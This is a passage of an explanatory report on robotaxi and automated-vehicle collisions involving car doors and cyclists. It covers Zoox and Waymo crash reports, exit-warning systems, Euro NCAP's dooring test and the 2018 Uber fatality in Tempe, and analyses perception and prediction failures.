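Section 22517 of the California Vehicle Code forbids people from opening a door on the traffic side unless it is reasonably safe, and from leaving it open for longer than they need to load or unload passengers. Durden may therefore have broken the law in either version, but that does not settle whether the robotaxi could have avoided the door.

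Zoox says that Durden declined medical attention. According to Miller, paramedics examined him, but he refused to go to hospital because he did not want to leave his damaged car unattended. He sought treatment after a tow truck took the Cadillac away. He also had neck and back pain.

### What the authorities know

Zoox said it would share its video with regulators but not with the public. California gives companies that test automated vehicles 10 days to report any collision that causes injury or property damage (California DMV, 2026), so Zoox's report was due by January 27. The department's list also includes a Zoox report dated January 17, 2025, but that concerns a different collision, exactly a year earlier. NHTSA's Standing General Order also requires a report, because the Cadillac needed a tow. Reports under that order usually include the automated car's speed, which would help to test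 both accounts.

SFist wrote that apparently nobody had filed a police report on the day of the crash. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1540* (2026) cites a TechCrunch article reporting that officers responded to the crash and that police were investigating. The entry also mentions a DMV review, but gives no outcome for either inquiry.

Zoox has not publicly linked a software change to the collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a Zoox recall from that summer, but that recall followed an incident in which a robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire. A company can update its software without a recall, so Zoox may still have changed how its robotaxis respond to doors.

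### Four lighter collisions with Waymo cars

Waymo's crash reports include several cases in which another vehicle's door touched one of its cars. The ADS was driving in all four cases below, and no injuries were reported.

The Waymo car had the best chance of avoiding a collision in Phoenix in January 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9883* (2025) describes a passenger car stopped at an intersection, in the middle of a street without a marked centre line. The Waymo car paused, then began to pass on the right at 2 mph. People in the other car opened both right-hand doors, and the rear one hit the front left side of the Waymo car. A car that stops in the middle of the street is often letting somebody out, and passengers usually get out on the right. The Waymo car could have waited longer, or left more room if the street was wide enough. In the Los Angeles collision of January 2026, a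 Waymo car was also passing a stopped car on the right.

Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9420* (2024) describes a collision in San Francisco in November 2024. A Waymo car was travelling at 3 mph in a passenger drop-off lane when the driver's door of a parked car opened and hit its front right side. People get in and out of cars in such a lane, so opening doors are not rare there. At 3 mph, a car that brakes after a 0.5 s delay can stop in about 0.8 m, which is less than the length of a door. The Waymo car could therefore have avoided a door that opened well ahead of it, but not one that opened beside its front wheel. The report does not specify how far away the door was when it opened.

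The other two collisions took place in San Francisco in May 2025. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10898* (2025), a Waymo car was waiting at a red light when an SUV parked at the kerb beside it. The light turned green, and the Waymo car had reached 3 mph when a passenger opened the SUV's rear door into the Waymo's rear left side. Most of the car had already passed the door, so braking would not have helped. The ADS could have taken the SUV's arrival as a sign that somebody would soon get out, but the only safe response would have been to wait at the green light.

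Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10928* (2025) describes a Waymo car that was stopped in a queue at a red light when a passenger in a parked car opened a door into its front left side. The Waymo could have avoided the contact only by stopping in a different position in its lane.

### Why doors often hit slow cars

These cars were standing still or barely moving. One reason is that a slow car spends longer beside each parked car. Braking cannot prevent contact if the door starts to open when the ADS car is already within its stopping distance, or while it is passing. For a car of length L, that period lasts

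time = d + v / (2a) + L / v

The first two terms are the stopping distance divided by the car's speed, v, where d is the delay and a the deceleration, as in the cyclist scenario. The last term is the time the car takes to pass the door. The table uses a delay of 0.5 s, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a car length of 4.7 m, about that of the Jaguar I-Pace in the Waymo reports.

| Speed | Within stopping distance | Passing the door | Total |
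|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mph (1.3 m/s) | 0.6 s | 3.5 s | 4.1 s |
| 11 mph (5 m/s) | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| 18 mph (8 m/s) | 1.2 s | 0.6 s | 1.8 s |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 1.4 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s |

The total hardly changes between 11 and 25 mph, so slowing down does little to reduce the chance of contact when a car passes within reach of a door. It does make the contact much gentler, because the car has only about a fifth of the kinetic energy at 11 mph that it has at 25 mph. People may also be less careful about opening a door beside a queue of cars than beside moving traffic.

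Reporting practices also explain some of the pattern. NHTSA warns in the notes to its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that access to crash data can affect what companies report. A robotaxi's sensors can record a scratch at 2 mph that two human drivers would settle between themselves or ignore. All four collisions happened before June 16, 2025. Since then, the rules have not required companies to report a contact that causes only minor damage, so fewer door reports after that date would not prove that robotaxis had improved.

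### What "struck" means in the statistics

In a presentation on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2026) examined 303 crashes in which an automated vehicle and another vehicle heading the same way collided at an angle or sideswiped each other. In 94 percent of them, the other vehicle struck the automated one. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that 82 of the 186 crashes (44 percent) that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County so far that year happened while its car was stopped.

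Given these figures, most such crashes probably did not begin with a robotaxi driving into somebody. But a robotaxi that is struck can still be partly to blame. One of NHTSA's examples of this type of crash began when a robotaxi's own passenger opened a door. The Waymo car in Phoenix was also struck, after choosing to pass an occupied car on the side where people get out.

### Why a door is hard to detect

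Perception software often represents a vehicle as a rigid box, described by the position of its centre, its length, width and height, and its heading. None of those numbers is the angle of a door. When a door opens, the software can handle the new sensor returns in several ways, each with a drawback:

- It can keep the old box and discard the returns from the door as noise. The planner then has no obstacle to avoid.
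- It can widen the box to include the door. If the door sticks out by 0.95 m, the centre of the box moves sideways by half of that. Over one second, a tracker could interpret this as a parked car moving into the lane at about 0.5 m/s.
- It can turn the box to fit the door. The parked car then appears to be steering out of its space.
- It can treat the door as a separate object. This keeps the shape of the car correct, but the new object has no history and no connection with the person about to step out.

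The second and third errors may still make the ADS car brake, though for the wrong reason. If the software then corrects the box, it no longer detects the supposed movement, and the car may speed up again beside an open door.

The change is also fast. The next table assumes that a door opens 60 degrees in one second at a constant rate. Its reach into the street is its length multiplied by the sine of the angle. The Coupe DeVille is a two-door car, and two-door cars usually have longer doors than four-door cars. The door length of 1.4 m in the table is a rough figure for such a car, not a measurement of Durden's.

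| Time after the door starts to open | Angle | Reach of a 1.1 m door | Reach of a 1.4 m door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6° | 0.11 m | 0.15 m |
| 0.3 s | 18° | 0.34 m | 0.43 m |
| 0.5 s | 30° | 0.55 m | 0.70 m |
| 1 s | 60° | 0.95 m | 1.21 m |

From directly behind, the door looks only as wide as the distance it sticks out from the parked car. When it starts to open, it is therefore almost edge-on to an approaching car, just when early detection would be most useful. If a lidar sends out a pulse every 0.2 degrees, neighbouring pulses are 7 cm apart at 20 m, so a door that has been opening for 0.1 s reflects one or two pulses from each horizontal sweep. Many pulses also pass through the window, so the reflections come mainly from the lower half of the door.

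Radar measures speed towards or away from the sensor very well, but the edge of an opening door at first moves almost entirely sideways. Cameras can capture more detail, including the gap along the edge of the door, although darkness and glare can hide it.

### Teaching the software about doors

One remedy is a door-state classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that a parked car has a door open. The predictor can use this probability as an input when forecasting, for instance, whether a person will step out or a cyclist will swerve. Such a network is hard to train because recorded examples are scarce and labels are missing. The nuScenes dataset, for example, labels vehicles as moving, stopped or parked, but has no label for an open door.

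Robotaxi companies publish little about how accurately their cars detect open doors, and a single accuracy percentage could mislead. If one parked car in a thousand has an open door, a program that labeled every car's doors closed would be 99.9 percent accurate. A classifier that detects 99 percent of open doors and wrongly flags 1 percent of closed ones would, among a thousand parked cars, flag about one correctly and about ten wrongly. A self-driving car that slowed down or moved over for every flagged car would do so unnecessarily about ten times out of eleven.

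Requiring three detections in a row would remove many of these false alarms, but not all, because a large wing mirror can resemble an open door in every frame. It would also add a delay. At ten frames per second, the third detection comes 0.2 s after the first, and a car travelling at 25 mph covers 2.2 m in that time. Zoox says its robotaxi identified Durden's door but does not say how soon.

An occupancy grid avoids the need to recognise a door at all. It divides the space around the car into small cells, perhaps 10 cm wide, and stores the probability that each one contains something. Each new scan updates the odds for a cell:

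new odds = old odds × P(return if occupied) / P(return if empty)

Suppose that earlier scans put the probability that a cell is occupied at 1 percent, and that a lidar return is nine times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one. After one return the probability rises to 8 percent, after two to 45 percent and after three to 88 percent. The door then appears in the grid as an obstacle even if the software was never trained to recognize doors. Engineers have to keep the probability for empty cells from falling too low, or a sudden obstacle would take even longer to show up.

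A basic grid only covers where things are now and does not predict that the door will swing further or that somebody will get out. The software can also use a more flexible outline, either by drawing a polygon around the sensor returns instead of a box or by representing the car as a body with hinged parts. With a hinge, it can forecast the door's movement much as it forecasts a cyclist's. For example, a door that has opened to 18 degrees after 0.3 s will reach 30 degrees 0.2 s later if it keeps opening at the same rate. The forecast depends on finding the hinge and the angle from very few returns, so an early estimate may be poor.

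### Leaving more room

Driving further from parked cars helps even if the sensors detect nothing. With 0.6 m between the ADS car and the parked one, the longer door in the table reaches the ADS car's path after about 0.4 s. With 1 m, it takes nearly 0.8 s, and the shorter door never reaches the path. At 1.3 m, neither door does, but a person who steps out past the door still could.

The street may not have that much space. In a lane 3.3 m wide, a car 2 m wide has 1.3 m to spare. If the parked cars reach the edge of the lane, the ADS car would have to drive right up against the line on the far side of the lane to clear the longer door. In the middle of the lane, it would have only 0.65 m on either side.

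A robotaxi could cross the lane line when the next lane is empty, but this has its own risks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes a recall that Zoox submitted less than a month before the collision with the Cadillac. Zoox vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections and could stop in front of an oncoming lane, sometimes because the software had mislabelled double-parked vehicles. Zoox reported no collisions from this fault. If Zoox made its cars give parked vehicles more room, they would cross lane lines more often, so the software would also have to classify parked vehicles more reliably.

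Motorcyclists can also make a small move to the left dangerous, because California allows them to ride between lanes. Zoox reported that on April 28, 2024, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly and hit the back of one of its test cars. A planner therefore has to check the space behind and to the left before it steers the car away from a door. If that space is not free, the robotaxi can slow down, or wait behind a car that somebody is about to get out of.

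Zoox's claim that contact was "unavoidable" may be correct for the last second before the collision. The unpublished video may show whether the width of the street and the traffic beside the robotaxi would have let it drive further from the Cadillac before then.

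## A robotaxi passenger's door and a cyclist: San Francisco, February 2025

Shortly after noon on Sunday, February 16, 2025, Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a marked bike lane on 7th Street in San Francisco, just before Market Street. A Waymo robotaxi had stopped at the kerb to her right to let passengers out. As she passed, one of them opened the rear door on the driver's side. She hit the door and then a second Waymo on the other side of the bike lane. An ambulance took her away for treatment.

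The door belonged to a robotaxi at the end of a ride, so it was predictable that somebody would get out, unlike in the Zoox collision, where a stranger opened the door of his own parked car. The automated driving system (ADS) was in control of both Waymo cars.

### Two accounts of the collision

Hanki sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, in June 2025. Her lawyers' *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (Stephenson and Noosha, 2025) sets out her allegations. Waymo gave its version in *Report 30270-9987* (NHTSA, 2025), the crash report it had to file under the Standing General Order.

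| | Alleged by Stephenson and Noosha | Reported by Waymo to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| First car | Parked beside the bike lane, at a kerb with a no-stopping sign | Parked at the kerb for a drop-off; no mention of a sign |
| Second car | Merging towards the kerb for a drop-off, and partly in the bike lane | Parked for a separate drop-off, with the bike lane between the two cars |
| Alert to the passenger | None | Not mentioned |
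| Injuries | Serious | "Moderate", raised from "minor" |

The position of the second car matters most for judging the driving software. If it was merging, it moved into a lane a cyclist was using, beside a car letting people out. That would come close to the invented scenario in which a door forces a cyclist into the path of an automated car. If it was already parked outside the lane, the problem was the narrow gap between the two cars.

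Neither account gives the width of that passage. If the bike lane was 1.8 m wide and the first car stood at its edge, a door 1.1 m long, opened to 60 degrees, would reach 0.95 m into the lane and leave 0.85 m. Handlebars are often about 0.65 m wide, so a cyclist would have about 10 cm on each side. Even by Waymo's account, Hanki may have had almost no room once the door was open.

The second car may have been merging when Hanki approached and then stopped by the time she reached it. The accounts would still disagree about whether it was in the bike lane, but recordings from the two cars could probably settle that.

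The evidence about the alert is weaker. According to Hanki, the passengers said at the scene that the car had not warned them. They then left. In the complaint, Hanki accuses Waymo of encouraging them to leave and of declining to identify them, but gives no details to support the first claim. Somebody had booked the ride through Waymo's app, so the company could probably identify at least one witness.

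Press reports have made one allegation sound stronger than it is in the complaint. The San Francisco Chronicle's opening lines, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537* (2026), describe the first Waymo pulling into the bike lane, whereas the complaint places it beside the lane. The database also lists the injuries Hanki alleges, including brain and spine damage. Waymo rated her injuries "moderate" within two weeks of the collision, when their full extent may not have been clear.

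### What the lawsuit has to prove

The complaint makes four claims: negligence, a defective product, intentional battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress. It also asks for punitive damages.

The negligence claim relies partly on laws about where cars may stop and when people may open doors. The sign at the kerb reserved the space for commercial vehicles with six wheels. Waymo's software chose the stopping place, so the parking part of the claim does not depend on what the passenger did. But a lorry driver could have parked there lawfully and opened a door into the same bike lane. Waymo could therefore argue that breaking the parking rule did not cause the injury.

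The product claim bears more directly on prediction. Hanki's lawyers argue that the design was defective because the car let passengers out at such a place and failed to alert them to a cyclist, and that Waymo had feasible alternatives. To assess this, a court would need to know what the car detected, when, and whether it gave an alert.

The battery claim is harder to support. The complaint defines intent as knowing with substantial certainty that harm will result. If one ride in a million ended in a dooring, ten million rides would almost certainly include at least one. But a company could know this without knowing that this particular passenger would hit Hanki. The same statistical argument could also apply to any large taxi company.

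The lawyers also accuse Waymo of misleading the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. They quote a safety plan in which Waymo says its cars take stopping and parking laws into account. That version dates from March 2025, after the collision, so it does not by itself show what Waymo had told the commission beforehand.

No public account reports a ruling on any of these claims. The case was still active in San Francisco Superior Court on June 12, 2026, according to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Turn San Francisco Bike Lanes Into Drop-Off Zones* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article.

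### How an exit warning works

Waymo calls its warning system Safe Exit. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* describes audio and visual alerts that tell passengers when a cyclist or other road user is approaching. The system uses the same sensors and software as the driving itself. Waymo has not published the rule that triggers an alert, but any system of this kind has to do three things:

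1. Detect the cyclist and estimate her position, speed and heading.
2. Predict whether she will pass within reach of the door, and when.
3. Alert the passenger early enough for the door to stay shut.

The software might need 0.5 s to confirm the cyclist's path, the message 1 s to play, and the passenger another 1.5 s to understand it and stop pushing the door. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers 12.5 m in those three seconds, so the car would have to detect her at least that far from the door.

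If the door opens while she is further away, she may be able to stop by herself. The table is based on an assumed reaction time of 1 s, followed by braking at 3 m/s².

| Cyclist's speed | Distance covered in 3 s | Distance she needs to stop | Time in which she would cover it without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 8.3 m | 4.1 m | 1.5 s |
| 15 km/h | 12.5 m | 7.1 m | 1.7 s |
| 20 km/h | 16.7 m | 10.7 m | 1.9 s |
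| 30 km/h | 25 m | 19.9 m | 2.4 s |

The last column gives the period in which the cyclist depends most on the passenger. At 15 km/h, she cannot stop in time if the door opens 1 s before she reaches it, so she has to swerve if there is room.

An earlier alert requires a longer forecast, which is less certain. A heading error of 5 degrees can shift a three-second forecast sideways by more than a metre, so on an open street the software may be unable to predict whether the cyclist will pass close to the car. A marked bike lane makes the prediction easier, because most riders stay in it.

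Safe Exit also warns cyclists that a door might open, by showing an icon of a passenger getting in or out on a display on the car's roof. A cyclist who notices the icon can slow down, or move over if there is room. Hanki had a second Waymo on her left, so a warning to keep away from the first would have been of little use to her.

### Why the warning may fail

A vehicle parked behind the robotaxi can hide the cyclist. Suppose a lorry is parked 1.5 m behind it and sticks out half a metre further into the street. A lidar in the middle of the robotaxi's roof then could not detect a cyclist riding 1 m from the robotaxi's side until she was about 5 m behind the sensor. At 15 km/h, she would reach the door little more than a second later. Other sensors on the car may have a better view. No account mentions a lorry on 7th Street that day, but the kerb was reserved for vehicles of about that size.

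The alert may also come too late if it sounds only when the passenger pulls the handle. If the passenger then takes 1 s to react, the door can already be open to 60 degrees. A robotaxi can start checking for cyclists earlier because its software tracks when the ride is ending. An unfastened seat belt is another sign that somebody is about to get out.

People can ignore an alert that comes in time. They may be talking, looking at a phone or half asleep, and a group of four may not realise which door the alert is about. Frequent alerts make this worse. If cyclists pass at random, one every 10 s on average, the probability that one will reach the door within the next three seconds is

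1 − e^(−3/10) = 26%

On such a street, a quarter of passengers would hear the alert, including those who had already looked and were waiting for the cyclist to pass. Some regular passengers might stop taking it seriously.

Waymo says it tested the alerts in several studies with employees and selected members of the public. It has not published how often the alerts stopped passengers from opening a door. Both groups may have been more attentive than ordinary passengers.

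### Holding the door shut

A car could instead delay the release of the door until the cyclist has passed. This would protect her even if the passenger heard nothing. For cyclists who pass at random at an average rate r, the average wait for a gap of at least T seconds is

wait = (e^(rT) − 1 − rT) / r

With one cyclist every 10 s and a gap of 3 s, the average wait is only 0.5 s. Three in four passengers would not wait at all, and the rest would wait about 2 s on average. The wait would be even shorter on most streets.

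The serious objection to a door that software can hold shut is that it adds another thing that could go wrong when a passenger has to get out at once, for example because the car is on fire or filling with water. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a case from a CNN investigation in which a passenger escaped through the window after a Waymo drove into floodwater.

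A common solution is an override, such as a second pull on the handle. Impatient passengers may learn to pull twice every time, but even then the delay between pulls helps the cyclist. If the second pull comes 1 s after the first, a cyclist riding at 15 km/h travels about 4 m in that time, which may be enough to clear the door.

The override also has to work without electricity. Governments negotiate international vehicle rules at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A draft discussed in UNECE's *UN R11* (2026) would require power-assisted door controls to keep working for at least 60 minutes after a loss of power, including on automated vehicles. The task force working on the draft, described in UNECE's *Proposal to establish a Task Force on Emergency Door Opening* (2025), also covers cars under water.

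Sliding doors, like those on Zoox's robotaxis, avoid part of the problem because they do not swing into the street. But a passenger can step out in front of a cyclist, so a warning is still necessary.

### Four more doorings by Waymo passengers

A similar collision had happened in San Francisco in September 2024, before Hanki's. A Waymo stopped for a drop-off with a bike lane on its right. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8685* (2024), a passenger opened the rear right door and an approaching cyclist hit it. The cyclist later went to an urgent care clinic.

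NHTSA's *Report 30270-9015* (2024) describes almost the same sequence of events in Los Angeles, just after midnight in November 2024. The cyclist was passing on the right of the stopped car and reported a minor injury. The report does not mention a bike lane.

NHTSA's *Report 30270-11205* (2025) describes a collision that began differently, with a Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in June 2025. A passenger decided to end the ride early, and the car stayed in its lane, shifted into park and turned on its hazard lights. A cyclist riding between it and the vehicles at the kerb hit the front right door as a passenger opened it. An ambulance took the cyclist to hospital with minor injuries.

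In March 2026, as described earlier, another passenger opened a door while the car was in a queue at a red light. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14232* (2026) adds that the passengers had their seat belts off because they were preparing to get out. It does not mention a request to end the ride.

| Date | Situation | Door | Side on which the cyclist passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Drop-off beside a bike lane | Rear right | Right |
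| November 2024 | Drop-off | Rear right | Right |
| February 2025 | Drop-off at the kerb, beside a bike lane | Rear left | Left |
| June 2025 | Ride ended early at a red light | Front right | Right |
| March 2026 | Queue at a red light | Rear right | Right |

Five collisions in about 18 months show that Hanki's was not an isolated case. The reports do not give a rate, and there may be other similar cases. Waymo told CNN that the incidents in its investigation were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

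A rule that passengers must get out on the right would have helped Hanki, because the first car was at the right-hand kerb. It would not have helped the other four cyclists, who were all passing on the right. The software therefore has to work out, for each stop, where cyclists can pass.

None of the five narratives mentions an alert. They don't establish whether Safe Exit detected the cyclist, whether it warned the passenger, or whether the passenger ignored a warning. Future reports would be much more useful if the reporting form included those three questions.

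### Is the stopping place more important than the prediction?

The next table uses invented numbers to compare a busy bike lane with a quiet kerb. In both places, one passenger in ten opens the door without looking, which is dangerous if a cyclist is less than 1.7 s away, and an alert would stop nine out of ten of the dangerous openings.

| Stopping place | Cyclists | Dangerous openings without an alert | With an alert |
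|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a busy bike lane | One every 10 s | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| At a quiet kerb | One every 10 min | 0.03% | 0.003% |

A stop beside the busy lane with a good alert is more than five times as dangerous as a stop at the quiet kerb with no alert. Stopping at the quiet kerb also reduces the risk when the sensors miss a rider or the passenger ignores the alert.

For the three planned drop-offs, the choice of place therefore probably mattered more than a better forecast of the cyclist's path. But moving the stop may make the passenger walk further, which matters a great deal to someone who is old or disabled, and the robotaxi may have to drive around the block if the nearest loading zone is full.

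A car that stops outside the bike lane can still endanger cyclists. In September 2024, the bike lane lay to the right of the stopped car, and the passenger's door opened into it. If a car instead pulls up to the kerb and blocks the lane, cyclists can't pass on that side, but they have to ride out into traffic to get around it. The car avoids both dangers only if it stops somewhere else or the street has a loading area that keeps doors clear of the bike lane.

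The two collisions at red lights did not happen at chosen drop-off points, so a warning or a delayed door release could help more in such cases. In the June 2025 case, the robotaxi could also have offered to drive to the next safe kerb before ending the ride, while still letting the passenger out immediately in an emergency.

### Waymo's position on bike lanes, and its critics'

Waymo has called picking up and dropping off passengers "a complex challenge", according to Hoodline. The company says its software has to balance the safety of people inside the car with that of people around it. Waymo supports more passenger loading zones and better protection for bike lanes.

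A Waymo policy manager made a related argument in Streetsblog USA's *We have more in common with urbanists than you might think* (2026). The manager described bike lanes, parking and kerb access as trade-offs without perfect solutions, and asked cities to set clear rules. According to the article, Waymo allows only one of its cars to wait for its next ride on each side of a block. That limit applies to cars between rides, so it would not have kept two Waymos from unloading passengers opposite each other on 7th Street.

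Christopher White, who heads the San Francisco Bike Coalition, disputes that Waymo is doing what it can. In Futurism's *Waymo Has a Bike Lane Problem*, he says that its cars stop in bike lanes "all the time", which he calls illegal and unsafe. He also alleges that Waymo told campaigners that staying out of bike lanes was "too high a bar" because customers want to get out there. Waymo did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

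road.cc, a British cycling site, reports White's related claim that Waymo programs its cars to pull into bike lanes. Both articles rely on an interview he gave to Streetsblog NYC, so they are not independent confirmation of what Waymo said. Photographs do confirm that the cars sometimes stop there. Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at UC Berkeley, took one near San Francisco's Ferry Building in June 2025, and said that the car lingered after its passenger had got out.

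The city's transport agency tells robotaxis and other ride-hail vehicles to use loading zones instead of bike lanes, Hoodline reports. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Unlike the crash reports, these notices create a record of illegal stops even if nobody gets hurt.

White's criticism is strongest where a legal loading zone is free nearby. Where none exists, Waymo is right that the city's street design limits its options, but it can still have the passenger walk farther instead of stopping in a busy bike lane.

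### Euro NCAP's dooring test

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings of new cars, tests exit warnings with a standard dooring test. It added the test in 2023, according to Racelogic's *Introduction*. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out the current version.

A dummy cyclist travels in a straight line past a parked test car, 1 m from its side, at 10, 15 or 20 km/h. Another car, parked 0.5 to 2 m behind the test car, partly blocks its sensors. On the first run, nobody touches the door, and the testers check whether the car informs the driver about the cyclist. On the second, a person in the driver's seat tries to get out when the cyclist is about two seconds from the rear edge of the door, which is 5.5, 8 or 11 m away depending on the cyclist's speed.

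Each combination of speed and distance has a score between 0 and 1. The times below are relative to the cyclist's arrival at the rear edge of the front door.

| Response of the car | Required timing | Score, driver's door only | Score, all doors on that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual information | At least 2.3 s before | 0.25 | Not available |
| Visual warning with sound or vibration | At least 1.7 s before | 0.5 | 0.75 |
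| Door held shut | From at least 1.7 s before until at least 0.4 s after | 0.75 | 1 |

A car that responds to the pull on the handle has only about 0.2 to 0.4 s to meet the limit of 1.7 s. The scoring favours holding the door shut, which makes sense because a warning at that point leaves the person very little time to react. The protocol allows an emergency override, such as a second pull. Drivers must not be able to turn the system off with a single quick press of a button.

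The test would be useful for robotaxis, but it leaves out much of what happened in the five collisions. The testers work in daylight, while three of the collisions happened late in the evening or around midnight. The obstructing vehicle is a small family car, not a lorry. The occupant gets out within three minutes after the car is switched off, whereas two of the Waymo passengers got out in traffic. A manufacturer can also earn the score for warnings on all doors without fitting a visual warning at the rear doors, where Hanki's collision began.

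The test also omits faster cyclists. A cyclist at 30 km/h can stop in time only if the door opens at least 2.4 s before she would reach it, so a system tuned only to pass the test could let the door open too late. Dooring accounts for 2 of the 20 points in the protocol, and the ratings are voluntary, so a manufacturer can sell a car without any exit warning.

### A German proposal for mandatory warnings

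Germany's transport ministry wants to require cars to warn people getting out about approaching cyclists, and the rule might also require cars to block the door briefly. The plan was still being drafted in June 2026, according to AB Dynamics' *Germany’s ‘dooring’ proposal* (2026). AB Dynamics sells equipment for dooring tests, so it would profit from such a rule. Yakin's *Germany plans mandatory car door alerts and auto-stop systems* reports that the German cyclists' association ADFC supports mandatory alerts.

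The proposal leaves open the most important technical choices, including how early the warning must come and whether it must cover the rear doors. If Germany requires cars to hold doors shut, it will also have to decide how people inside can get out. It is well placed to do this because it chairs the UNECE task force on opening doors in an emergency.

International rules are less advanced. In UNECE's *Thoughts on next steps for advanced driver assistance systems under GRVA* (2025), experts recalled that participants in earlier talks had considered the technology immature. China replied that this had changed in seven years and that 10 percent of its market now had such systems. China and Germany then proposed joint research in UNECE's *Proposal to conduct research on potential regulatory activities* (2025).

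A first workshop followed on April 1, 2026. According to UNECE's *Door Opening Warning Systems (DOWS)* (2026), participants reviewed accident data from the two countries and concluded that they needed data from more countries. No binding international rule on exit warnings existed then. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so even a new one would not require Waymo to change its doors in San Francisco.

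## A woman pushing a bicycle: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of Sunday, March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, on foot, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber was using the car to test its automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Herzberg's death was probably the first of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving vehicle, according to *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020).

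A car door can open with only a second or two of warning, but the Uber car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact, from about 107 m away, with nothing between them to hide her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's data to reconstruct what followed. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the best public record of a classification error leading to a prediction error.

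### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand through lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. "Other" was the system's label for an unknown object.

| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still | No |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still | No |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | No |
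| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stays still, or along the left through lane | No |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still | No |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still | Partly |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Yes |

Until 1.5 s before the impact, none of the paths predicted for her conflicted with the car's, so the car did not respond to her. The ADS then planned to steer around her on the right, as if she were a stationary object. But she was walking in that direction, and within 0.3 s the planned path no longer avoided her.

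At 1.2 s before impact, the ADS wrongly classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the car's own lane. Its forecast now showed a collision, but the ADS still delayed braking for a second. It sounded an alarm 0.2 s before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before impact and braked 0.7 s after. The car had already slowed a little from 45 mph because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

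According to early coverage, such as KJZZ (2018), the system first detected the woman 6 s before impact and recognized the emergency 1.3 s before impact. Those figures come from the board's preliminary report.

### How the system lost her movement

Uber's software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as static.

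Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a new object several times while she was crossing the road.

The distances below are estimates that assume the woman was walking at about 1.7 m/s, as the lane widths and the point of impact suggest.

| Time before impact | Distance from the kerb she had left |
|---|---|
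| 5.6 s | 3.0 m |
| 4.6 s | 4.7 m |
| 3.6 s | 6.4 m |
| 2.6 s | 8.1 m |

The car's lane began about 10.2 m from that kerb. The first two positions are enough for a forecast:

speed = (4.7 − 3.0) / 1 = 1.7 m/s

time until she enters the lane = (10.2 − 4.7) / 1.7 = 3.2 s

This simple forecast, made 4.6 s before impact, puts her in the car's lane 1.4 s before impact. The ADS recorded her partly in the lane at 1.5 s.

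A single position is not enough to calculate speed, because someone 8.1 m from the kerb could be walking towards the car's lane, walking away from it or standing still. A second position 0.1 s later helps little, because the woman moved only 17 cm in that time, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error.

But the lost history does not fully explain the wrong forecasts, because the class stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 s before the impact. Herzberg moved nearly 2 m sideways in that time, yet the system still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her actual movement. This is an inference, since the NTSB cautions that the forecasts depended on more factors than its timeline lists.

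The system wrongly predicted either that an object would stay still in the left lane or that a bicycle would keep riding along it. Both forecasts left the right lane free, so the system could switch between them repeatedly without causing the planner to slow the car.

Discarding an object's past positions when its class changes can be sensible. If a tracker loses a pedestrian behind a van and attaches her track to a passing cyclist, combining the two sets of positions gives a false speed. But a new label on an object in the same place is weak evidence that the object is new. A system can keep the positions and treat the class as uncertain, for instance by weighting the forecasts for a pedestrian, a bicycle and a vehicle by their probabilities. Had Uber's system done this, it would have detected that something was moving across the road at walking pace.

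### The assumption about crosswalks

The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

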